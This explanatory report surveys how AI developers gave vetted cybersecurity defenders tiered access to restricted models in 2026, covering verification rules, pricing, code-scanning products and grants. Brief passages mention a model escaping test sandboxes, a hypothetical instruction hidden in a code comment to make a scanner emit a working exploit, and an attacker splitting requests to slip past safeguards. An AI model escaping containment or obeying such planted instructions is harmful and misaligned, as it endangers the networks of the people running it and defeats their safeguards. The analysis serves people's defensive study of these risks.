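Anthropic also thought defenders had little time, because it expected many other AI companies to have models of similar strength within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Inviting the maintainers of the most widely shared code first is a sensible way to use a short head start, since each maintainer can protect many others. But it leaves out almost everyone who has to install the patches, check their own settings and respond to attacks. Anthropic planned to reach more of these people by expanding its application program.

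### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic replaced the restricted model three times between April and November. Its power increased, its price fell, and the way to get it changed.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Direct access for cybersecurity | Main change for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 50 invited organizations, then about 200 | First access to a model of this strength |
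| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Much lower price, similar or somewhat greater ability |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | A small set of vetted organizations | More reliable at building exploits |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Organizations approved through the Cyber Verification Program | Higher scores on cyber tests, lower price |

Everyone who had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said users would find the new model comparable to the old one or somewhat stronger in most cases. The price fell by 60%, to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the $375 scan would now cost $150.

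In April, organizations outside the program could not use Mythos Preview at all. From June, anyone could use Fable 5 for ordinary programming and most other work, so membership added only the cyber help that Fable 5's classifiers blocked.

#### The interruption in June

Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12 because an export-control order barred people who were not US nationals from using either model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign staff at American companies as well as defenders at international partners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so members in the United States also lost access to Mythos 5.

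The order did not mention Mythos Preview, and for a while members were unsure whether they would lose that too. Some kept it, including the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, which confirmed to reporters that it still had access, according to Techzine. Mythos Preview, the older and more expensive of the two models, was now the only one members could use.

On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Wingrove and Metz describe. About 100 US organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure reportedly regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). That was roughly half the size of the whole program.

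The government lifted the controls on June 30, but the remaining members did not all regain access at once. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other US partners and to international ones. An organization's location had therefore become important in deciding when it could use the model, regardless of how many people depended on its code.

#### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

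Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, still only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its new Cyber Verification Program.

By the time Mythos 5.2 was released in November, security teams could apply for access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The example scan would cost $120, about a third of its price under Mythos Preview. Approved users can also pay double for a faster mode.

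Anthropic's own tests show a clear improvement in cyber ability over two months:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 89.6% | 81.3% |

On CVE Rediscovery, named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the new model failed about half as often as the old one. The right-hand column, which may matter more to organizations that Anthropic never invited, shows that Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's less restricted line, outscored the Mythos model that only a small set of vetted organizations could use in September. Opus 5.5 was run without its safeguards, so a team approved to use it might get about as much help as those organizations did then, if the team's access tier lifted enough of the blocks.

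Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of sandboxes, the sealed-off environments for testing software (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). If a member runs the model on live malware or working exploits, an escape could put the rest of the member's network at risk. The finding comes from controlled tests, so it is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in members' own systems.

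The 30-day data retention rule also became somewhat more flexible. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run automated safety checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic would not need to hold them. Until that is ready, eligible Cyber Verification Program customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2. This could make the model usable for organizations that cannot store sensitive code or records of their security weaknesses on a supplier's servers.

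## Programs that security professionals can apply to join

Since October 2026, organizations that Anthropic never invited to Project Glasswing have been able to apply for a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program. Before then, the program had a single level of access and loosened safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI has taken applications since February for Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now runs as Daybreak.

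Anthropic and OpenAI both consider an applicant's work as well as their identity. Someone who analyzes malware needs fewer blocks lifted than someone who breaks into systems with permission, and so gets a lower access tier. Higher tiers lift more blocks at both companies. Anthropic offers the same models at every tier, while OpenAI reserves some models for its higher tier.

### Anthropic's three tiers

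Anthropic currently sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
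| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library can get the same models as a team that tests power grids, but will run into far more blocks. The tiers change only the cyber safeguards. Safeguards for other fields, such as biology, stay on for everyone.

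The main difference between Defense Access and Red Team Access is that Defense Access does not cover penetration testing. Todd writes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that even with Red Team Access, Anthropic blocks actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. An organization that applies for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In the program's first weeks, Anthropic placed each applicant in the highest tier that its application supported and aimed to reply within seven business days.

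Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must prove that they are authorized to test critical systems and list the tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, because most of such a company's security work is defensive.

Glasswing's members entered this tier without a new review for the current models. Anthropic had chosen them mainly because many people depend on their code, so a company that maintains a web browser may be in the same tier as specialists in attacking power grids.

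Anthropic does not explain in its rules what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. The company says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. A foreign company may therefore meet every published requirement and still have to wait for a political decision.

### What Anthropic asks for as evidence

Besides identity, Anthropic considers whether applicants do the work they describe and whether their accounts would be hard to steal. Anyone who steals an account gets the same relaxed safeguards as its owner, so higher tiers have stricter security requirements.

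- **Defense Access:** The organization needs multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. It must also replace the keys that connect its software to the model at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it needs a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys.
- **Red Team Access:** The organization already needs phishing-resistant logins, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.
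- **Specialized Access:** The organization also needs a single company-wide login system and malware protection on managed devices.

Applicants attest to these controls, so Anthropic relies partly on their word, but it can enforce some of them itself. For instance, a workspace in Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until its key settings meet the tier's requirements. A background check is much harder to verify from outside.

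For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of the applicant's work. A company's in-house team must document the company's security program, which it can do with a recognized security certificate or a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities) that has run for at least a year. The team also names its leader, gives its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also submits professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

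Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, such as an entry in a public register or a page on the certifying body's site. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This preference makes sense because it is much harder for a criminal to get an accreditation body to list a fake company than to write a convincing profile.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, written by a security practitioner, compares these programs to banks' "know your customer" checks. A bank learns each customer's normal activity so that it can spot unusual activity, and it examines higher-risk customers more closely, as an AI company would examine customers who do offensive security work. The practitioner also wonders whether Anthropic is mainly worried about safety or about its legal liability for attacks that use its models.

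### A test of the tier boundaries

Anthropic ran the same attack scenarios under each tier's safeguards to check that the tiers behave differently. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the test, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage attack under realistic constraints. The test is hard enough that GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, though it did well on isolated hacking tasks.

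Todd reports that in Anthropic's trials, the model never got past the first prompt under the public safeguards. The safeguards blocked 46 of 50 trials under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50 trials, the same success rate it had with no safeguards.

Fifty trials are plenty to show that Defense Access and Red Team Access are very different settings, because a result of 46 blocks against none would practically never happen by chance if the two had the same blocking rate. They are too few to measure either rate precisely. By the usual 95% standard, 46 blocks in 50 fit a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 97%, and no blocks in 50 fit any rate up to about 7%. A tier that blocked one attempt in twenty would still have a reasonable chance of getting through the whole test without a single block:

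$$(1 - 0.05)^{50} \approx 0.08$$

The matching results for Red Team Access and no safeguards also don't rule out a difference between them. Completing 34 of 50 trials is consistent with a true success rate between about 54% and 79%. A test of this size would probably not detect a drop of five percentage points in members' success rate caused by the remaining safeguards. All these ranges would be wider if the 50 trials were repeated runs of a few scenarios, since a model that fails a scenario once is likely to fail it again.

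Four trials got through under Defense Access, and Todd does not report how they ended. If the model succeeded in them as often as it did without safeguards, two or three ended in a complete simulated attack. Alternatively, the model may have done so little in them that there was nothing to block.

More trials of the same kind would narrow the ranges, but they would not test an attacker who hides their intent and spreads out their requests. Defense Access lets members validate vulnerabilities, so an attacker could ask for help with one vulnerability at a time and put the attack together without the model. Because the benchmark consists of offensive work, it also doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks incident responders doing work the tier permits.

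### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began in February with automated identity checks for individuals and a request form for teams. In April it added further tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The most permissive model at the time was GPT-5.4-Cyber. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes its limited release to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

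By May, most approved defenders were using GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier refusals. This was enough for most defensive work, including reverse engineering compiled programs and checking that a patch works. OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide from detection or exploit somebody else's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure who needed to do penetration testing or similar work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told applicants that ordinary approval did not automatically include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

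Even users approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber complained that it kept refusing requests. It completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's in-house test, far fewer than GPT-5.6-Cyber later did. OpenAI also published the models' answers to a request for a tool that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a method, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol at both of its settings.

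#### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August, OpenAI reorganized the levels into two access tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as triage, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and vulnerability research. OpenAI currently treats its models as follows:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
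| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards in most cases | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-5.4-Cyber is no longer on the list. GPT-5.5-Cyber remains available to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from its developer service on February 1, 2027.

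A Blue member has to choose between OpenAI's newest general models with the standard blocks and somewhat older ones with fewer blocks. But if an organization has approval for Red, its Blue users can also get fewer refusals on the models in the table's second row.

Anthropic's Defense Access has no such lag, since it includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's approach is more cautious, because someone wrongly approved can do less damage with an older model. But honest defenders on Blue may also be working with weaker tools than OpenAI could provide. OpenAI has said it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users.

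The restrictions are tightest on GPT-6 Cyber. In *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, Johnson (2026) reports that only some Red customers got it at first. These customers must meet additional identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests high-risk work. Customers who connect to it through their own software must also register the network addresses they use.

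#### How OpenAI verifies people and teams

Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. Before starting the identity check, they need a paid OpenAI plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present. They must also have turned on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval.

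An organization applies to OpenAI once, through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about its security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Anthropic's lists of accepted certificates and documents are much more useful than these criteria to someone deciding whether to apply, although a dishonest applicant could also use them to learn what to forge.

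OpenAI has not published a deadline for its decisions. If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant describes passing the identity check but then getting a message that OpenAI could not verify them or that the account was ineligible. Anthropic's program had verified the same person instantly. In another thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia reports trying about ten times with an identity card and a passport.

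Two complaints don't establish how often honest people fail verification, and OpenAI may have had good reasons it would not disclose. But it has admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It corrected the error, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited those users to reapply. This suggests that the process approved some accounts without proper verification, and it may also have rejected honest people.

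### A student bug hunter

The two sets of rules are easier to compare when applied to particular people. The first is a 20-year-old student who looks for vulnerabilities in the evenings and may have found a login flaw in an online shop. The shop's bug bounty permits this kind of testing.

The student can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a personal subscription, the usual identity check and a description of their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It counts independent bug bounty research as internal use if the student follows the bounty's rules, so they don't need separate permission to work on the shop's site.

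The student's track record could matter. In October, Claims Journal listed a track record among the entry conditions for researchers. Anthropic's current rules don't explicitly require one, but the company advises applicants to make their bounty profiles public. A student with several accepted reports should have a good chance of getting in. A beginner can offer little besides an ID and a promise, and may first have to earn a few bounties without the model's help.

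Defense Access would let the student check whether the login flaw is real, but not develop it into a full attack, which the shop might want to see before deciding how serious the flaw is. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are.

OpenAI would let the student do much the same range of work through Daybreak Blue, but the student would first have to buy a security key. A university account may not work, because Advanced Account Security doesn't support accounts that an institution manages or email domains that it has claimed. A student who loses every login method and recovery key could lose the account permanently.

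If the student were 17, OpenAI would refuse the application regardless of their record. The student also couldn't apply for Daybreak Red at any age, because OpenAI now accepts Red applications only from organizations. At the August launch, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, and a few individuals may still have Red access as exceptions.

### A small penetration-testing firm

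A four-person firm has tested local companies' networks for two years. It needs Red Team Access because Defense Access would block much of its core work.

A well-known firm can support its application with a single proof in its own name, such as an accreditation for penetration testing or full membership in an international association of incident response teams. This firm has neither, so Anthropic asks for all of the following:

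- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

If two of its four employees are certified, the firm can probably assemble this in a day. A consultant who works alone can't, because the list requires two testers. But either could skip the list with one recent credit, in the company's name, for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. That seems generous, because finding a vulnerability takes skill but is weak evidence that a company handles its clients' systems responsibly. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who meets the criteria.

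The security requirements may be more trouble than the paperwork. If the four testers use their own laptops, the firm will have to buy and manage company devices. It will also have to run background checks on people who may have worked together for years.

Approval still doesn't let the firm use the model for its clients. For that, it must apply again to offer a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, so the whole process would take about three weeks if it met both targets. Until the firm gets this second approval, it can test its own systems, but using the model on a client's network would be grounds for removal.

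At OpenAI, the firm would need Daybreak Red and would face a similar problem. The ordinary program allows work on any system whose owner has authorized it but prohibits using Daybreak for customers. OpenAI sends companies that do client work to a separate partner program. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners can use Blue or Red in penetration tests for their clients but cannot hand over access to the model.

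The partners OpenAI named in August include two security specialists, NCC Group and SpecterOps, and very large companies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC. Other security companies can ask to join. OpenAI gave no minimum size or list of accepted evidence in that announcement, so a small firm would have to apply or talk to the sales team to find out whether it has a realistic chance.

The contract is also riskier for a small firm. Under OpenAI's terms for organizations, a customer that breaks the access rules must cover third parties' claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. If a tester attacked the wrong company's server by mistake, the claim could easily be more than a four-person business could pay.

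Staying out of these programs can also hurt a small firm. In June, Axios observed that competitive advantage in cybersecurity, which had long depended mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to models. If larger rivals get approval several weeks earlier, they can offer faster or cheaper tests in the meantime, and the small firm may lose clients for reasons unrelated to the quality of its testers.

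### A municipal utility

A city-owned water utility serves 60,000 people. Its three IT employees look after the office network and the computers that control the pumps, and nobody on staff does penetration tests.

A municipal utility is the easiest case for Anthropic's program. Todd lists municipal utilities and regional hospitals among the operators eligible for Defense Access regardless of size. The utility supplies its registration details, describes its work and attests to the security controls, and it could have an answer in two days. If someone broke into the office network, the staff could use Mythos 5.2 to analyze the malware and work out which systems the intruder had reached.

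The utility might find it harder to meet the December 15 deadline than to complete the application. It will need phishing-resistant logins and a system that issues temporary credentials to replace its access keys. A large company has people who do this routinely, but at the utility the work would fall to the same three employees who keep the pumps running.

Anthropic advises organizations that depend on outside penetration testers to have the testing firm apply. The utility could therefore hire the four-person firm once the firm had both of its approvals. The firm could test the office network with Red Team Access, but it may not be able to test the pump controls, because Anthropic reserves authorized penetration testing of critical infrastructure for Specialized Access. The rules do not make clear when a server at a water utility counts as critical infrastructure.

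A strict reading would leave few testers able to use these models on the systems where an attack could do the most harm. That is defensible, since a careless test of a pump controller could cut off a city's water. But a small utility could then struggle to find an approved tester and have to rely on testers who work without the models.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to defenders of the computers that run power, water and transport systems. A visiting engineer may help a utility with three IT employees more than a higher access tier would.

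OpenAI has separate application forms for companies and governments, and a city-owned utility might fit either. The choice could affect its contract, because government bodies approved through the government route have additional terms. Government bodies are also exempt from the duty to cover third parties' claims if they cannot legally accept it. Daybreak Blue would cover the utility's everyday defense. The utility could hire one of OpenAI's partners for penetration tests without applying for access itself.

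## Security products that deliver findings without exposing the model

A hospital can benefit from a restricted model without applying for access to it. If a developer builds the model into a security product, customers receive findings or patches but cannot prompt the model. This arrangement is called output-only access.

When Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code scanner, Claude Security, in August 2026, it argued that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it toward harmful work. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do this, so the developer can serve many more people.

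Claude Security reaches far more organizations than Project Glasswing, which had about 200 members. By October, thousands of organizations had used it to find over a million vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's figures in KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026). The scanner launched in April on Opus 4.7 and gained Mythos 5 only in late August, so these figures are better evidence of the product's reach than of what Mythos added.

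Customers can buy a Mythos scan without approval from the Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*. But they need a Claude Enterprise plan and a premium seat for each user, which rules out most students and volunteer maintainers.

### A scan with Claude Security

Suppose the hospital has written its own website where patients can read their test results. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes the current process, which would go roughly like this:

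1. An administrator turns on the scanner. The engineer creates a project and connects the website's repository, the place where its code is stored. A project can hold up to eight repositories.
2. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of how someone might attack the system. The engineer can correct it and add documents, such as a plan of the hospital's network.
3. A Mythos model scans the code, following data from one file to another. Claude then tries to disprove each suspected vulnerability before reporting it. The first scan may take minutes or hours.
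4. The engineer receives the findings and opens one in Claude Code to prepare a patch, using a model the hospital already has access to.
5. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to apply it. Claude keeps scanning as the code changes, marks the finding as fixed when the patch arrives, and reopens it if the problem returns.

At the August launch, each finding came with a category from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a confidence rating, a severity rating and a suggested fix. A flaw that let a logged-in patient read someone else's results by changing a number in the web address would probably be rated high severity. Anthropic reserves "critical" for flaws that let anyone on the network read and change data without logging in.

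Findings now also include the relevant lines of code and an explanation of how an attacker would reach them. Two scans of the same code can produce different results because the model decides what to investigate as it goes. A scan that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove the website is safe.

The engineer never talks to Mythos during this process. Each project's chat runs on a model the team picks from those its organization allows. Anthropic also offers a Claude Security plugin for Claude Code. The plugin uses the models in the customer's account, and Mythos scans run only in the main app.

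Users can still influence the scan, because Mythos works from their code and their threat model. In principle, a malicious customer could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the model to include a working exploit in its explanation. Output-only access makes this harder, though not impossible, because the attacker has to wait for a scan and pay for it instead of rewording a request every few seconds.

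### Models inside other companies' products

A code scanner is of little use to a hospital that buys all its software, but Anthropic also works with companies that sell hospitals their security tools. CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Wiz were building Opus 4.7 into their platforms in the spring, according to daily.dev's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. In August, Anthropic said it was working with partners to do the same with Mythos 5.

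In these products, the model runs in the background on a defined task, and the customer sees only the result. Suppose a monitoring tool detects that a nurse's account logged in at 3 a.m. and copied thousands of files. The tool could send the logs to Mythos with a fixed instruction to judge whether somebody has stolen the account. An engineer would get an alert and a recommended response, but would have nowhere to type a request for an exploit. Anthropic says it and its partners also check that the model stays within its task.

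OpenAI's partner program works in a similar way. When it began in June, security companies could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals in their products and services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). In August, OpenAI added more ways for firms such as Cisco and IBM to use its models, including in managed services, Axios reported.

These arrangements let a developer vet one security company instead of each of its customers. How much protection they give depends on the product's design. If the security company added a chat box that passed any question straight to the model, its customers would have nearly direct access. Consulting firms can instead put a person between the client and the model. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) names Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among the firms helping clients use Claude for tasks such as code review and incident response. A consultant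 can turn down a suspicious request but can serve far fewer customers than software can.

### Security agents from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also sell agents that find and fix vulnerabilities, but the agents differ in how much they keep from the user.

| Product | Who can use it | What users can influence | Model or setting behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Repositories, threat model, background documents | Mythos, for scans in the app |
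| Codex Security Cloud | ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro users | Repositories, threat model | Daybreak Blue, inside the product only |
| CodeMender | Google Cloud customers | Code to scan, context, choice of model | General Gemini models |

#### Codex Security

OpenAI began testing this agent with a small group of customers in 2025 under the name Aardvark. It renamed the agent Codex Security and opened it to more customers in March 2026. A lone maintainer can use the agent by buying a Pro plan.

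The cloud version connects to a customer's code on GitHub and builds a threat model that the customer can edit. It tries to reproduce each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment, then proposes a patch for a person to review. By June, it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases.

OpenAI's *Codex Security* says that the product's cloud version includes Daybreak Blue access, which applies only inside that product. Customers therefore get some benefit from looser safeguards but can't use them elsewhere, much as Claude Security's customers can't use Mythos outside a scan.

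OpenAI also offers a plugin and a command-line version, which users run themselves. With the plugin, they can write guidance before a scan, such as an area of the code to prioritize. A model used as a scanner keeps its safeguards unless the developer loosens them, and the cloud version's Blue access doesn't carry over to these tools. In *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, Sébastien expected OpenAI to quickly add the features missing from the early command-line version, but he thought its refusals would be harder to fix because they came from a policy decision.

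#### CodeMender and Google's other agents

CodeMender began as an internal project at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, which unveiled it in October 2025. Google opened a preview to customers in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, users type commands to find, verify and fix vulnerabilities. To verify a vulnerability, the agent builds the program and tries to exploit the flaw.

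CodeMender users can choose among three general Gemini models, which Google's customers can also prompt directly, so the product doesn't restrict access to a dangerous model. Google adds prompts, tools and procedures that make an ordinary model better at security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that Google plans to support other companies' frontier models. If one of those were a restricted model, how tightly CodeMender limits users' requests would matter much more.

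Google's separate Fairwind Program, introduced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), gives governments and selected partners limited access to Google's cyber defense tools. In October, Google began offering its Gemini 4 Argon model through Fairwind, with what *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) calls "guardrail-free access". Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

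Only Google's own researchers can run Big Sleep, an agent that Google announced in 2024. A maintainer may get a report from them on what the agent finds but cannot start a scan. By contrast, Google offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model from April 2025, to selected organizations and professionals for research.

### When a finding reaches an attacker

Anthropic treats a finding as much safer than access to the model, but a detailed finding is also useful to an attacker. Claude Security lists the affected files and lines, the conditions an attack needs and the damage it could do. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* says the product's findings also include the steps used to validate the flaw and their output.

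If the customer sets up a test environment that matches the real system, Codex Security can also create a working proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates the flaw, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. This gives the security team stronger evidence, but it also means a product can deliver an exploit to someone who never prompted the model for one.

When a finding doesn't include an exploit, an attacker still has to write one. ExploitGym tests whether AI agents can do this for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's general GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 26% of cases, and the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in 39.5%. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was much wider. Keeping the strongest model away from an attacker can therefore still help after a finding leaks, at least when the flaw is hard to exploit. It would not protect the hospital's patient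 website, where the attacker only has to change a number in the address.

The danger lasts until the hospital fixes the flaw. If its team received 20 findings a week and took two weeks to fix each one, it would have about 40 open findings at any time. Two weeks is realistic for difficult cases. In May, Anthropic reported that serious open-source bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Companies can often patch their own code faster because they don't have to coordinate with volunteers.

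Findings can also reach more people than the customer intends. Claude Security can send new findings to chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira, and anyone who steals a user's access token can read whatever that user can. Administrators can limit this by restricting who sees each project.

Even so, a thief who got into the hospital's Claude Security account would mostly learn about flaws in the hospital's own code, while one who took over an account with direct access to Mythos could look for ways into other organizations too. A leaked finding can still do harm, but the harm is more contained, which is the best reason to accept Anthropic's argument.

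### Scanning code that belongs to someone else

The harm is contained only if customers scan their own code, which Anthropic's terms require. The terms forbid scanning code licensed from another company or open-source projects outside the customer's own codebase.

The technical checks are weaker than the rule. For code on GitHub, an owner of the account must install Anthropic's app and grant it access. For code on many other services, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token. Both steps show that the customer controls a copy of the code, but not that they own it. Anyone can copy a public open-source project into a private repository, and an intruder could do the same with stolen code.

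Anthropic does not offer zero data retention for Claude Security, and each account belongs to a paying organization. If a customer misused a scan, investigators could begin with the retained data and the account holder, but neither would stop the customer from getting the findings.

An attacker also has less need to cheat than in August, now that Fable 5.1 lets the public look for vulnerabilities in source code. The scanner may still be more thorough, because Anthropic has built a process around the model and checks each finding several times. But someone with a stolen codebase can now get much of the same help through an ordinary account.

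The rule prevents some useful scans. Even if the supplier of the hospital's records software agrees to share its source code, the hospital can't scan that code with Claude Security because it only licenses the software. The supplier would have to run the scan itself, which doesn't help if it is out of business or uninterested.

### A penetration tester who needs an exploit

Output-only access works least well for people whose job is to attack systems with permission. The four-person testing firm from the earlier example couldn't scan a client's code under its own account, because the code belongs to the client. Many of the weaknesses it looks for, such as reused passwords, forgotten accounts and badly configured firewalls, aren't in source code.

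A patch also doesn't show how far an intruder could get, which is the client's main question. To find out, the tester may need to exploit one flaw, use it to reach another machine and then try something else there. Codex Security's proofs of concept come closer to this than Claude Security's findings, but each one demonstrates a flaw in a particular project. The tester needs to direct the model in order to change course during the attack.

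The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company that had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model completed work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is a customer testimonial in OpenAI's launch announcement, so it is weak evidence of how often direct access produces such results. But the work it describes, specialist research into new vulnerabilities, is hard to reduce to a fixed task with a fixed output.

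Anthropic seems to accept this limit, since it announced the expansion of its Cyber Verification Program alongside output-only access.

The two kinds of access can work together. The hospital could scan its patient website with Claude Security, fix the simple flaws and give the remaining findings to its testers. The testers could then use their own approved access to work out which flaws an intruder could combine to reach patients' records. Only the testers, not the hospital's staff, would need a model that writes exploits.

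## Grants, usage credits and the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

A developer decides what a defender pays separately from which safeguards apply. For example, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, its defensive tier, at half the commercial price. The same entities can request Daybreak Red, the penetration-testing tier, but they pay full price for it. A city-owned water utility would therefore get the discount for analyzing malware but not for testing how far an attacker could get.

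| Scheme | Announced | Support | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | 2023, enlarged February 2026 | $1 million fund, then $10 million in credits | None from the grant itself |
| Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Members use a restricted model |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | August 2026 | $35 million in credits | None from the grant itself |
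| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September 2026 | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and other support | Includes OpenAI's cyber models |

The amounts are hard to compare. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the $1 billion as AI credits, but OpenAI's total also covers the other support in the table. The value of credits also depends on what the developer charges for its models, and the developer can change those prices.

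### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program predates its verified-access program by more than two years. In 2023, OpenAI offered grants in increments of $10,000, as credits, direct funding or equivalent support. According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the program had reviewed over a thousand applications by March 2025 and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3% of those that applied.

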